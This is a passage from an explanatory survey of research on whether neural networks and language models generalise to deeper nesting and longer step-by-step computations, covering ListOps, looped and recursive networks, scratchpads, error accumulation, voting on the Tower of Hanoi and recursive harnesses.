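Guessing would score 12.5 per cent. The eight-layer network made no errors on chains like those in training, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the limit.

All the layers in this network share one set of weights, which turns the stack into a loop. An ordinary transformer has separate weights in every layer, as does the Neural Enquirer, so both may have to learn the same operation several times. Sharing weights makes every operation available at every step. It also lets a designer run the loop more times on harder problems, as the Neural GPU does with its repeated convolution. But the network still has to learn a step that keeps working when it is repeated more times than in training.

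### ListOps

The usual test of nesting is ListOps, which Nangia and Bowman (2018) introduced. In one of their examples, [MAX 2 9 [MIN 4 7] 0], the inner list gives 4, so the answer is the largest of 2, 9, 4 and 0, which is 9. The other operations are the median and the sum modulo 10, which is the last digit of the sum. Every answer is therefore a single digit, and guessing is right one time in ten.

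A network that reads from left to right has to store a partial result for every open list, so the memory it needs grows with nesting depth. In Nangia and Bowman's experiments, an LSTM reached 74.4 per cent accuracy. A network that received the correct tree structure with each problem reached 98.7 per cent with a much smaller hidden state. Two networks designed to infer the tree did worse than the LSTM.

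The example above also shows that a problem in this test can look deep but need only a shallow calculation. No digit is larger than 9, so the answer is 9 whatever the inner list contains. Csordás and colleagues therefore made a version that measures depth only along the branches that affect the answer. Length is another complication, because deeper expressions are usually longer. *Beam Tree Recursive Cells* (2023) points out that tests on longer ListOps inputs don't measure how well a network copes with depth alone, and adds a separate test for it.

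### Keeping values until they are needed

In a nested expression, the outer numbers must stay unchanged while the network evaluates the inner ones. An ordinary transformer layer tends to alter every position. The Neural Data Router adds a *copy gate* that allows a position to skip a layer:

h ← g ⊙ u + (1 − g) ⊙ h

Here h is the vector at one position, u is the layer's proposed new value, and g is a gate with entries between 0 and 1. The network computes the gate after attention, so whether a position changes can depend on whether its inputs are ready. The gates start nearly closed, at about 0.05, so a position mostly keeps its value unless the network learns to change it.

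The second addition is *geometric attention*, which favours the nearest match. If P(i, j) is the probability that position j has what position i is looking for, the attention weight is

A(i, j) = P(i, j) · Πₖ [1 − P(i, k)]

where k runs over the positions closer to i than j is. If two positions both match with probability 0.9, the nearer one gets a weight of 0.9 and the farther one gets 0.09. This suits nested expressions, where an operation's arguments are usually close by.

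Csordás and colleagues trained the network on expressions up to five levels deep and tested it on expressions seven and eight levels deep. The two tasks were ListOps and nested addition and multiplication modulo 10. All the networks in the table were at least 98 per cent accurate at the training depths.

| Network | Arithmetic, depth 7–8 | ListOps, depth 7–8 |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 47% | 74% |
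| Transformer with relative positions | 77% | 79% |
| LSTM | 74% | 71% |
| Neural Data Router | 98% | 99% |

In a ListOps example that the researchers examined, the attention maps followed the structure of the expression. The network worked on the innermost lists in parallel, then used each result as an argument of the list outside it. Each operation took two passes through the loop, one to connect the arguments to the operation and one to write the result. At that rate, eight levels of nesting would need 16 passes, plus a few to read out the answer. The researchers trained with 20 passes and tested with 24, so they had to know roughly how deep the problems would be.

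Training and test inputs both had at most 50 symbols. This separates depth from length, but it leaves open whether the method works on long expressions. In *On the Design Space Between Transformers and Recursive Neural Nets*, Ray Chowdhury and Caragea (2024) tested the method on long expressions after training on expressions with up to 100 symbols, six levels of nesting and five arguments per list. They also tested their own design, the continuous recursive network.

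| Test | Transformer | Neural Data Router, 24 passes | Neural Data Router, 48 passes | Continuous recursive network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth 8–10, up to 100 symbols | 63% | 95% | 91% | 100% |
| Depth up to 20, 200–300 symbols | 19% | 33% | 29% | 99.9% |
| Depth up to 20, 900–1,000 symbols | 10% | 18% | 14% | 99.4% |
| Depth up to 10, 15 arguments per list | 16% | 56% | 61% | 46% |

The Neural Data Router again handled a few extra levels of nesting but failed on long expressions. It did not simply run out of passes, because 48 are enough for 20 levels at two passes each, and doubling the number of passes lowered its scores on the first three tests.

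### Merging neighbours

The continuous recursive network treats an expression as a row of items and merges neighbours until one item is left. *Modeling Hierarchical Structures with Continuous Recursive Neural Networks* (Ray Chowdhury and Caragea, 2021) illustrates this with six items grouped as ((x₁, (x₂, x₃)), (x₄, (x₅, x₆))). The first pass merges x₂ with x₃ and x₅ with x₆. The second merges x₁ with the first result and x₄ with the second, and the third merges the two remaining items.

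To make the merging trainable, the network uses soft decisions. It gives every item a merge probability c, which is the chance that the item should join its neighbour on the right. Every item also has an existence value e, which starts at 1:

e ← e · (1 − c)

Once an item has merged, its existence value is near 0, and later passes skip it when they look for neighbours. The network stops when every item except the last has an existence value near 0, so deeper expressions get more passes. Training supplies only the answers, so the network has to learn which items to merge.

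After training on ListOps problems of up to 100 symbols, the 2021 version was still 96.8 per cent accurate at 900 to 1,000 symbols. In a second task, the network had to work out the logical relationship between two formulas. It trained on formulas with up to six operations and scored 93 per cent on those with 12, compared with 69 per cent for an LSTM and 48 per cent for a transformer. Making the network combine items strictly from left to right, instead of letting it choose what to merge, reduced its accuracy on ordinary ListOps problems from 99.6 to 83.4 per cent.

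The design assumes that merging neighbours can solve the problem, which is true of any bracketed expression, but it doesn't help with every kind of extension. The last row of the table above shows a large drop on lists with 15 arguments, perhaps because the network has to store more to find the median of 15 numbers than of five.

A fixed merging order works less well. *Length Generalization with Log-Depth Recurrent Units* (Pert, Alrajeh and Russo, 2026) describes a network that always merges items in pairs, regardless of where the brackets are, so 200 symbols take eight rounds. After training on sequences of up to 40 symbols, it had perfect accuracy at lengths up to 500 on 18 of 21 tasks that a machine with a fixed number of states can solve, such as deciding whether the number of ones is odd or even. A fixed number of states is not enough for ListOps, because the number of open lists can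 grow without limit.

Pert and colleagues trained seven designs on ListOps problems with at most three levels. One of their comparisons isolates the effect of nesting fairly well. On test problems of 101 to 200 symbols with up to 14 arguments per list, their own network scored 65 per cent when the maximum depth was three and 42 per cent when it was five. The best of the other designs fell from 68 to 41 per cent. No design averaged more than about 53 per cent on the tests with five levels. The continuous recursive network was not among the seven.

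### Training a loop without showing it the steps

In *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization*, Fan, Du and colleagues (2024) trained looped transformers, which repeat one block of layers. They told the network how many passes to make for each training example, and compared its output with the correct answer only after the last pass.

The varying number of passes pushes the network towards a reusable step. If copying seven symbols takes seven passes and copying eight takes eight, the same block has to produce a finished answer after either number. That would be hard for a block that did most of the work in the first few passes. The network also adds the original input back in at every pass so that it doesn't lose information.

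Fan and colleagues trained a network on inputs shorter than 20 symbols. It could then tell, with almost no errors, whether a string of more than 40 bits had an odd or even number of ones. It also copied strings and added binary numbers nearly perfectly at lengths ten beyond the training range, where an ordinary transformer failed. In these tests the researchers supplied the right number of passes. Without that number, the network could run for longer and use the answer from the pass where its confidence was highest. This worked well on tasks such as addition, where extra passes didn't change the finished answer. It worked less well on the other tasks when each input had its own stopping point.

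These tasks repeat one step along a row of symbols, so the experiments test length rather than nesting. Other researchers later trained looped transformers on nested expressions and got much worse results.

### A transformer that evaluates the innermost brackets first

Ito, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations*, designed a one-layer transformer to simplify bracketed expressions as a person would. In each pass, the network replaces the most deeply nested sub-expressions with their values and leaves everything else unchanged. It repeats this until no brackets remain.

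To find the deepest brackets, the network counts 1 for every opening bracket and −1 for every closing one, and keeps a running total from the left. It does the same from the right with the signs reversed. For ((1 or 0) and (not 0)), this gives:

| Symbol | ( | ( | 1 | or | 0 | ) | and | ( | not | 0 | ) | ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count from the left | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
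| Count from the right | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Larger of the two | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Group | – | A | A | A | A | A | – | B | B | B | B | – |
| After pass 1 | ( | · | · | 1 | · | · | and | · | 1 | · | · | ) |
| After pass 2 | · | · | · | · | · | · | 1 | · | · | · | · | · |

The network takes the larger of the two counts at each position, because the count from the left leaves out the closing bracket of each group and the count from the right leaves out the opening bracket. The highest value in the resulting row is 2, and the positions with that value form two separate groups, A and B.

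Within each group, attention then adds up the vectors of the operator and its operands at the operator's position. Each symbol's vector has a single 1, in a different place for each symbol, so the sum for group A contains one "or", one 1 and one 0. A small network after the attention step acts as a look-up table and turns this sum into the symbol 1. For group B, the sum contains one "not" and one 0, which also gives 1. The other positions in the two groups become blank.

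The first pass leaves (1 and 1). The second pass finds a single group, evaluates it to 1 and removes the last brackets. All the counts are now zero, which is the signal to stop. The expression had two levels of nesting and took two passes.

Ito and colleagues prove that this works for fully bracketed Boolean expressions of any depth, with weights they chose by hand. Each pass reduces the depth by one without changing the expression's value, so an expression of depth d takes d passes to evaluate.

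### Training it on two levels

They then trained the design from random weights on expressions of depth one and two. The counts and groups must be exact, so the network rounds many of its weights and intermediate values, which would normally leave no gradient to train with. They used *straight-through estimators*, which round the values during the calculation but compute the gradient as if no rounding had happened. Gumbel-softmax, which the Neural Language Interpreter uses for a similar purpose, was much less stable here.

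| Task | Parameters | Successful runs | Accuracy at depths 3–30 | Longest test input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean logic | 280 | 9 of 10 | 100% | 7,441 symbols |
| Arithmetic modulo 10 | 924 | 10 of 10 | 100% | 18,085 symbols |
| ListOps, up to three arguments | 4,416 | 9 of 10 | 100% | 41,389 symbols |

The tests used 100 problems at each depth. One would expect perfect scores once training has succeeded, because a deeper problem requires no new kind of calculation. Each pass replaces an inner expression with an ordinary symbol, so the network only has to evaluate expressions with one operation. ListOps has 4 × (10² + 10³) = 4,400 of these, since each of its four operations takes two or three digits, and the training data contained all of them. A network that groups the brackets correctly and evaluates all 4,400 expressions correctly will be right at any depth. As with Wei's multiplication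 network, checking all of these expressions would be stronger evidence than testing any number of random deep problems.

Ito and colleagues gave standard looped transformers the same bracketed inputs and the same training on two levels. They tried three ways of encoding positions and supplied the correct number of passes at test time. They also tested the continuous recursive network on ListOps.

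| Network | Arithmetic, depth 3 / 10 | Boolean, depth 3 / 10 | ListOps, depth 3 / 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ito and colleagues | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| Looped transformers | 10–23% / 0–5% | 50–61% / 12–48% | 37–43% / 7–12% |
| Continuous recursive network | not tested | not tested | 67% / 17% |
| Guessing | 10% | 50% | 10% |

The looped transformers scored close to chance at depth three on two of the tasks, and at or barely above chance on all three by depth ten. Brackets in the input are therefore not enough to make the task easy. The comparison is weak for arithmetic and ListOps, however, because only one run in five for each position encoding learned the training depths in the time allowed, and the table includes only those runs.

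The continuous recursive network had about 118 times as many parameters as the ListOps version of Ito and colleagues' design. It scored 17 per cent at depth ten after training on two levels, but over 99 per cent on expressions up to 20 levels deep after training on six. The two tests used different versions of ListOps, but the depth of the training examples probably explains much of the gap. A network trained on only two levels can succeed by learning one method for inner lists and another for outer ones. With six levels, it is much harder to succeed without learning a general rule.

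### What was learned and what was supplied

Ito and colleagues' network didn't need deeper examples because the general rule was already in the design. The designers hard-coded the steps that compute running totals, select the highest count, form groups, restrict attention to one group at a time, and leave everything outside the groups unchanged. They also supplied the stopping rule. During training, they set the number of passes to each problem's depth and specified that the answer should appear at the position of the outermost operator. In ListOps, two inner lists can be adjacent and would form a single group, so the designers added a blank after every closing bracket to separate them.

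The network had to learn whether to count each symbol as 1, −1 or 0, which symbols attention should add up, and the value of each one-operation expression. Boolean logic has seven symbols, so there are 3⁷ = 2,187 ways to assign the counts, and the successful runs found the right one. The look-up table that holds the values of the one-operation expressions accounts for about three quarters of the 280 parameters.

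The network learns its operations from final answers, while the brackets and the network's design determine the order in which it applies them. In Neural Programmer, by contrast, the designers wrote the operations and the network learned their order. Learning operations this exact by gradient descent is a real achievement, since small errors in any of them would ruin a calculation with thousands of symbols. The result is evidence that a network can learn exact operations within a supplied procedure, but it doesn't show that a network can discover how to evaluate nested expressions.

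The procedure also limits what the network can do. Ito and colleagues acknowledge that it counts brackets and doesn't infer structure. A question such as "How long was the game with fewer participants than the game in Arden?" is nested but has no brackets, so the network would have no way to find which part to solve first. Adding up the symbols discards their order, so 5 − 3 and 3 − 5 would look the same. The procedure can't handle long addition either, because brackets don't show how a carry links one column to the next. Fan and colleagues' less specialised loop could learn binary addition, but it was reliable only somewhat beyond the lengths it was trained on.

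### Chains of stored facts

In all these tasks, the input contains everything the network has to work on. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026) instead studied nesting over facts stored in a network's weights. To work out "the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*", for example, the network must recall that John Lennon performed the song and then that Yoko Ono was his spouse. Each fact in the chain is called a *hop*. The networks were *recurrent-depth transformers*, another name for looped transformers, with a block of four layers, and the facts were invented.

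Their first experiment kept the depth at two hops and tested new combinations. The training data included 40,000 single facts, but 5 per cent of them never appeared in a two-hop question. An ordinary transformer with eight layers could not combine the facts in that 5 per cent, however long it trained. It recovered the first fact only in its late layers, and the layers after that had not stored the second. A four-layer block that ran twice, with the same amount of computation, learned to combine them because the second pass could use everything the first pass had stored. It learned this long after it had memorised the training examples.

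The second experiment tested depth. The data had 200 entities and ten relations, and each question gave a starting entity and a list of relations to follow, one per hop. Training began with one and two hops and added another hop whenever accuracy reached 95 per cent. Finding the rule was the hardest part. One network took more than 1.3 million training steps to learn four hops, but few more to go from four to 19.

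| Passes in training | Deepest level learned | Reached with more passes | Reached after training on only 12 hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 13 hops | 17 hops | 14 hops |
| 8 | 16 hops | 24 hops | 19 hops |

With the same number of passes as in training, the networks did poorly on any question deeper than those they had trained on. Running the loop for longer let them handle deeper questions, but only if they had trained with more than four passes. Six passes of a four-layer block make 24 layers and eight make 32, so the networks used about two layers per hop. At that rate, 24 hops would need about 12 passes.

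Kohli and colleagues also trained a network whose number of passes varied at random between two and eight. Unlike Fan and colleagues, they did not match the number to the question's difficulty, arguing that this is usually unknown in practice. This network learned to answer deeper questions than the networks with a fixed number of passes. When trained on only 12 hops, it reached 19, the same as the network with eight fixed passes.

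More passes eventually did harm, an effect known as *overthinking*. As the loop went on, the score of the correct answer rose above that of the highest-scoring wrong answer, peaked and then declined. The peak was lower for deeper questions, so a smaller decline could produce a wrong answer. For the network with a varying number of passes, going beyond 15 did not improve results on questions deeper than those in training. A stopping rule helped to avoid unnecessary passes by ending the loop when the output had almost stopped changing and the network was fairly confident. Ito and colleagues' network avoids the problem because it produces exact symbols after every pass and stops when no brackets remain.

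The results also depended on the starting weights. The networks above started with weights that made each pass leave its input unchanged. When five runs of the same design started with ordinary random weights instead, some could answer deeper questions with more passes, but another gained nothing from the extra passes.

On an earlier version of the data, networks trained on up to 40 hops did well on 80-hop questions, which seemed to show much deeper composition. To check this, Kohli and colleagues replaced parts of a network's internal activity during a 60-hop question with activity from a different question. Only changes near the end of the list of relations had much effect on the answer. The network was skipping most of the chain, because the last few relations were often enough to identify the final entity. In the later data, no relation links two entities to the same one, so chains with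 the same relations but different starting points always end in different places. A network that ignores the beginning of the chain therefore can't find the answer. On this data, the eight-pass network could handle questions with at most 24 hops.

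## Does writing out intermediate steps help?

A looped network keeps its intermediate results in vectors. A network can also write them as symbols and read them back later, which usually helps a lot. Supervising the intermediate steps helped the Neural Enquirer answer nested questions, and writing steps out helped Pruthi and colleagues' models handle new orders of operations. Written steps give a network somewhere to store results, and training on them also teaches it which steps to take, but many experiments add the storage and the training at the same time.

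### A program's output in one go

In *Learning to Execute*, an early attempt without intermediate steps, Zaremba and Sutskever (2014) trained an LSTM to read a short Python program one character at a time and then output the number it prints. One program sets j to 8,584, adds 920 to it eight times, adds 1,500, and prints the result plus 7,567. The LSTM had to output the answer, 25,011, with only its hidden state to hold the running total. The researchers therefore used only programs that can be evaluated in a single pass with a fixed amount of memory. They allowed no nested loops, and one of the two numbers in any multiplication had to be small.

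Training depended heavily on the curriculum. Moving gradually from easy programs to hard ones sometimes worked worse than using the hardest programs from the start. Adding a random mix of difficulties to that progression worked better, and an LSTM trained this way added two nine-digit numbers with 99 per cent accuracy. But this is the accuracy per character, and the researchers supplied the correct earlier digits before each prediction. If errors were independent, about 90 per cent of ten-digit answers would be entirely correct.

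### Training on every step

Reed and de Freitas (2015), in *Neural Programmer-Interpreters*, trained a network on intermediate steps. The Neural Programmer-Interpreter (NPI) is an LSTM that runs named programs. At each step, it receives the current program, its arguments and the symbols under a few pointers on a scratch pad. It outputs the next program to call, the arguments to pass on, and the probability that the current program has finished. When one program calls another, ordinary code saves the caller's hidden state on a stack and starts the new program with a hidden state of zero. The most basic program moves a pointer or writes a symbol.

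To add 96 and 125, the program ADD alternates between ADD1, which adds one column, and LSHIFT, which moves the pointers one place to the left.

| Column | Sum | Digit written | Carry written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 6 + 5 = 11 | 1 | 1 |
| Tens | 9 + 2 + 1 = 12 | 2 | 1 |
| Hundreds | 1 + 1 = 2 | 2 | – |

The training data are *execution traces*, which list every call in order. After training on sums of up to 20 digits, the NPI made no errors at any length tested, up to 3,000 digits. It also learned bubble sort, which repeatedly sweeps through a list and swaps neighbours that are in the wrong order. After training on 1,216 traces of lists with up to 20 numbers, it could sort lists of up to about 60. On longer lists, the pointers swept the wrong number of places. An LSTM trained on the same lists without the intermediate steps failed on lists of more than 25 numbers.

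The traces only partly explain the success on addition. Reed and de Freitas also trained an ordinary LSTM without traces. It received both digits of a column together, starting with the units, and wrote each digit of the answer immediately. It generalised to just over 2,000 digits. This layout gives the network both digits when it needs them, whereas the NPI has to move its pointers to read them.

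The NPI could also build a new program from old ones. Reed and de Freitas froze all its existing weights and trained only two new program vectors. It learned to find the largest number in a list perfectly, by calling the sorting program and then moving the pointers to the end. However, the training traces specified which programs to call, so the researchers had worked out the composition themselves.

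### A proof for numbers of any length

While the NPI runs ADD, its hidden state carries over from one column to the next. After a thousand columns, the state may be unlike any it reached in training, and only testing can show what the network will do. Cai, Shin and Song solved this in *Making Neural Programming Architectures Generalize via Recursion* (2017) by changing the traces. In their version, ADD adds one column, moves left and calls itself. Each call starts with a hidden state of zero, so the network handles the remaining columns as a new, shorter sum.

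A program that calls itself is *recursive*. Every call to the recursive ADD takes a small, fixed number of steps and involves only two neighbouring columns: the one it adds and the one it moves to. This allows a proof by induction:

1. The first call starts at the units column with a hidden state of zero.
2. If the network handles this pair of columns correctly, it writes the right digit and carry, moves left and calls ADD.
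3. The new call also starts from zero and meets another possible pair of columns, so the same reasoning applies.
4. When the pointers reach a blank column, the network stops.

A network that handles every possible pair of columns correctly will therefore add numbers of any length. The current column holds one of 100 pairs of digits, with or without an incoming carry, and the column to its left holds one of 100 pairs of digits or is blank. That gives 200 × 101 = 20,200 cases, but 19 of them would require a multi-digit number to start with a zero, which leaves 20,181. Cai and colleagues checked exactly that many problems, and their trained network solved them all. The proof assumes that both numbers have the same length and that the code for the pointers, scratch pad and stack works correctly.

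Testing alone would not have distinguished the versions of addition with and without recursion. After training on sums of up to three digits, the version without recursion also added 5,000-digit numbers correctly, but no finite test can prove that it always will. For sorting, ordinary tests clearly showed the difference between the two versions.

| Task | Training | Test length | Without recursion | With recursion |
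|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bubble sort | 100 traces, lists of 2 | 3 | 6.7% | 100% |
| Bubble sort | 100 traces, lists of 2 | 90 | 0% | 100% |
| Quicksort | 4 traces, lists of 5 | 20 | 30% | 100% |
| Quicksort | 4 traces, lists of 5 | 70 | 0% | 100% |

Bubble sort needed recursion in every loop whose length depends on the list. With recursion only in the outermost loop, accuracy was 10 per cent on lists of four elements. For quicksort, a single list of ten numbers was enough to verify the network, because sorting it produces every situation that can arise.

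Wei's multiplication network would also allow this kind of exhaustive check. The check works only when the possible situations are few enough to list, which rules out inputs such as images of handwritten digits. Cai and colleagues proved that the network had learned a recursive procedure exactly, but it did not have to discover the recursion, because the traces already contained it.

### Text as memory

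A language model can use the text it writes as a *scratchpad* for intermediate steps. In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) trained transformers to write the steps of a calculation before the answer. For 29 + 57, the model writes that 9 + 7 gives 6 with a carry of 1, then that 2 + 5 + 1 gives 8 with no carry, and finally 86. The models had up to a billion weights and were trained on sums of up to eight digits, then tested on sums of nine and ten digits. On these longer sums, models trained without the steps failed completely, whatever their size, while those trained with a scratchpad did better the larger they were.

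Writing out intermediate steps helps a transformer in three ways. Each new symbol passes through all the layers, so a longer calculation gets more successive computation. Attention can retrieve an earlier result from the text, so the network doesn't have to preserve it in its internal activity. Writing also rounds values to exact symbols. If the network represents a carry internally as 0.9, it writes a 1, and the next step starts from that. A Neural Turing Machine doesn't round its values this way, so small errors can build up.

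| Task | Answer only | With scratchpad |
|---|---|---|
| Polynomials, four worked examples in the prompt | 8.8% | 20.1% |
| Polynomials, after fine-tuning | 31.8% | 50.7% |
| Generated Python programs, after fine-tuning | 20% | 41.5% |
| Python programs by people, fine-tuned on 374 tasks | 10% | 5% |

For the Python programs, the scratchpad recorded each line the program ran and the value of every variable afterwards. In the last row, the scratchpad made results worse, probably because 374 tasks were too few to learn to produce such a record. Later models trained on far more data. *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python* (2026) describes Code World Model, which has 32 billion weights and trained on execution traces from more than 120 million Python functions.

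*Chain of thought* is a looser form of the same idea, in which the model writes its reasoning in ordinary sentences. According to *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), a scratchpad stores results for later steps to reuse, while a chain of thought only lists them in order. Neither method checks that each step follows from the one before. A scratchpad also grows with the calculation, and models may not use a very long one reliably.

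### How errors add up

If each step is right 99 per cent of the time and errors are independent, a chain of 100 steps is entirely right 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 37 per cent of the time. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turned this calculation round to find how many steps H a model can complete with a success rate of s when its accuracy per step is p:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

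| Accuracy per step | Success over 100 steps | Steps for a 50% success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 99% | about 6,900 |

A model that makes a tenth as many errors per step can complete chains about ten times as long with the same chance of success. Raising accuracy on each step from 99 to 99.9 per cent therefore makes a large difference to a long calculation, even though it only slightly improves the score on a test of single steps.

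The formula assumes that the error rate stays constant and that nothing corrects a mistake. Sinha and colleagues tested the first assumption by giving language models a dictionary that paired words with numbers. On every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Qwen3-32B, a model with 32 billion weights, was almost perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns fewer than half its runs were still free of errors. With a constant accuracy of 99 per cent per turn, 86 per cent of runs would still have been free of errors after 15 turns.

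To find out why, they replaced some of the models' earlier answers with wrong ones. The more wrong answers the history contained, the more mistakes the models made at turn 100. Accuracy also fell somewhat even when the whole history was correct, so length itself contributed to the decline. *Reasoning models*, which write long chains of thought before answering, were not affected by earlier mistakes.

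Errors can also depend on one another within a single long answer. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, proposed that small inaccuracies in attention build up as the text gets longer, and that an answer goes wrong when the largest resulting error crosses a threshold. For a task of length c, their formula for accuracy is

a = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2)

where r measures the noise, q is roughly the number of wrong symbols that compete with the right one, and Γ and γ are the gamma function and its incomplete version. When q is 2, the formula simplifies to a = 1 − exp(−1/(rc²)). The table compares this case with independent errors, setting both to 50 per cent at length 100.

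| Length | Independent errors | Raju and Netrapalli's formula, q = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 71% | 94% |
| 100 | 50% | 50% |
| 200 | 25% | 16% |

Their curve stays high for longer and then falls more steeply. Only the length has changed, although the model can seem to lose an ability suddenly.

They tested the formula on eight tasks with about 200,000 prompts, using three reasoning models: DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. One task was to multiply 7,869 by longer and longer numbers. Unlike the formula for independent errors, this one fitted well almost everywhere. It failed for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, perhaps because the model used different methods at different lengths. When the prompt prescribed one method, the formula fitted again.

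A good fit doesn't prove that attention is the cause, because a curve with two adjustable parameters can fit many patterns. In a second experiment, when prompted to treat the numbers as polynomials, which labels every digit with its place, Gemini 2.5 Flash multiplied more accurately than Gemini 2.5 Pro did with an ordinary prompt. This gives the explanation some support, because these labels should make it easier for attention to find the right digit.

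### Checking, retrying and voting

Mistakes matter less if they can be caught and corrected. If a check detects nine out of ten wrong steps and the model redoes them correctly, accuracy per step rises from 99 to about 99.9 per cent, and the chance of getting all 100 steps right rises from 37 to about 90 per cent. Retrying the whole chain also helps. Three independent attempts, each with a 37 per cent chance of success, include at least one correct answer about 75 per cent of the time, but a person or a program has to identify it.

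Voting works without a checker if the right answer is the most common one. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues used voting on the Tower of Hanoi in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025). In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. A puzzle with n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 20 disks take at least 1,048,575.

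For every move, their program made fresh calls to GPT-4.1 mini, a small language model. Each prompt contained the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model had to give the next move and the resulting position. The program kept collecting answers until one was k votes ahead. If the right answer has probability p and there is only one rival, the right answer wins with probability

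p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

At an error rate of one in a thousand, close to the measured rate, a single vote per move would produce about a thousand errors over the whole puzzle. The chance of finishing without an error is about 35 per cent with k = 2 and 99.9 per cent with k = 3. The system used k = 3 and made all 1,048,575 moves correctly.

Voting fails when the model tends to repeat the same mistake. Replies that were too long or badly formatted were much more likely to be wrong, so the program discarded them. Even so, one move needed 18 rounds of voting.

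Starting each call with a fresh prompt has the same effect as Cai and colleagues' recursion, because a call late in the puzzle looks much like an early one. But the researchers supplied the strategy and their program handled the sequence of calls, so the language model only had to carry out one step at a time.

### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

*Faith and Fate* (Dziri et al., 2023) studied how language models handle multiplication and other multi-step tasks. As Raju and Netrapalli recount, these experiments led to the suggestion that the models lack the expressive power to compute composed functions. Proofs that chain of thought increases what a transformer can compute have since weakened that explanation, and the question became whether models can carry out long procedures reliably.

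*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) tested reasoning models without tools on the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles, using a simulator to check every move. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk Hanoi puzzle, which takes 31 moves, almost every time. The models began to fail at seven or eight disks, and accuracy fell to nearly zero on larger puzzles. Reasoning let the models solve larger puzzles than versions of the same models that answered directly, but it did not prevent the eventual failure.

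Two other results seemed to show that the models' failures were more than careless mistakes. The models wrote less reasoning as the puzzles approached the size they failed at, although they had room to write more. Adding the solution algorithm to the prompt did not help.

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) objected that the original test required models to write out every move. When asked instead for a short program that solves the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 15 disks, several models did so with very high accuracy. This preliminary test separates knowing a procedure from carrying it out, because the model writes only the program and the computer makes all 32,767 moves. The comment also argued that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty, because each move in the puzzle is easy to choose.

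Shojaee and colleagues answered that tools would defeat the purpose of their test. They also rejected some critics' view that the models had simply run out of space, because the first error came much too early, typically around move 40 of 255 with eight disks. They did remove Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and the largest river-crossing puzzles, which need a boat for four people when they had allowed only three.

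Sinha and colleagues think the models failed at execution, not planning, because they followed the correct plan for many moves before making an error. This would explain why the algorithm didn't help, since giving the plan to a model that can already produce it adds little. Raju and Netrapalli gave models an explicit rule for every move, and accuracy still collapsed along the curve their formula predicts.

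Accuracy can fall suddenly as puzzles get longer even if errors are independent. DeepSeek R1 solved 18.2 per cent of eight-disk puzzles, which take 255 moves, and almost none with nine disks, which take 511. If errors are independent, the eight-disk score implies 99.3 per cent accuracy per move. At that accuracy, the model would solve only 3 per cent of nine-disk puzzles. With 25 attempts at each size, a score of zero would not be surprising.

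Some results don't fit this explanation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first error before move 50 with 12 disks, but after move 100 with 10. It also failed a river-crossing puzzle that takes only 11 moves. Choosing a safe crossing requires some search, so the planning itself may have failed there.

If the Hanoi failures are errors of execution, the models may still be able to reason, but they don't execute operations exactly. An ordinary program running the same algorithm would never make an illegal move. In an example from *BeyondBench* (2025), a small language model made 22 correct moves in a 127-move puzzle, then made an illegal one, and still announced at move 63 that it had finished.

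The number of steps models can complete has risen quickly. In Sinha and colleagues' look-up-and-add task, without writing out the steps, DeepSeek-V3 could not complete even four in one turn. DeepSeek R1, its reasoning version, completed more than 100, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 more than 2,100, all without tools. A model with independent errors would need an accuracy of about 99.97 per cent per step to have an even chance of completing 2,100 steps. Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the sizes at which models failed in 2025 are not current limits. The task repeats a single pair of operations and supplies the plan, so it measures reliable execution more than the ability to find new combinations.

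### Language models inside programs

A *harness* is the ordinary program around a language model that controls what goes into each prompt and carries out the model's commands. Many harnesses add every command and result to one growing prompt, so a long task eventually produces prompts unlike any in training. *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab, 2026) studies an alternative, the Recursive Language Model (RLM), which keeps the input outside the prompt. The main model writes code that cuts the input into pieces, calls a language model on each piece and combines the results.

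Zhang and colleagues call a task *locally in-distribution* when each call to the language model gets a familiar kind of input, even if the whole task is new. For example, code can count the complaints in 10,000 messages by looping through batches of 50, having a language model label each batch, and adding up the counts. With 20,000 messages, the loop runs twice as many times, but each call still receives 50 messages.

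A model with 30 billion weights was trained by reinforcement learning on short versions of six tasks, then tested on versions 2 to 64 times longer. In the RLM harness, performance on the short and long versions improved together. Without a harness, the model often did better on the short versions but improved less on the long ones. For tasks that code alone can solve, such as following links in a graph, a harness without calls to other models also worked well. The calls mattered when the pieces of a task required reading and judgement.

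Training on short tasks transferred only weakly to eight harder benchmarks with different structures. The table gives average scores for the newer Qwen3.8-27B.

| Set-up | Average score |
|---|---|
| Model without a harness | 30.5 |
| RLM harness, no extra training | 46.1 |
| RLM harness, reinforcement learning on short tasks | 48.5 |
| RLM harness, reinforcement learning on synthetic tasks | 52.9 |
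| RLM harness, imitation of solutions to synthetic tasks | 58.5 |

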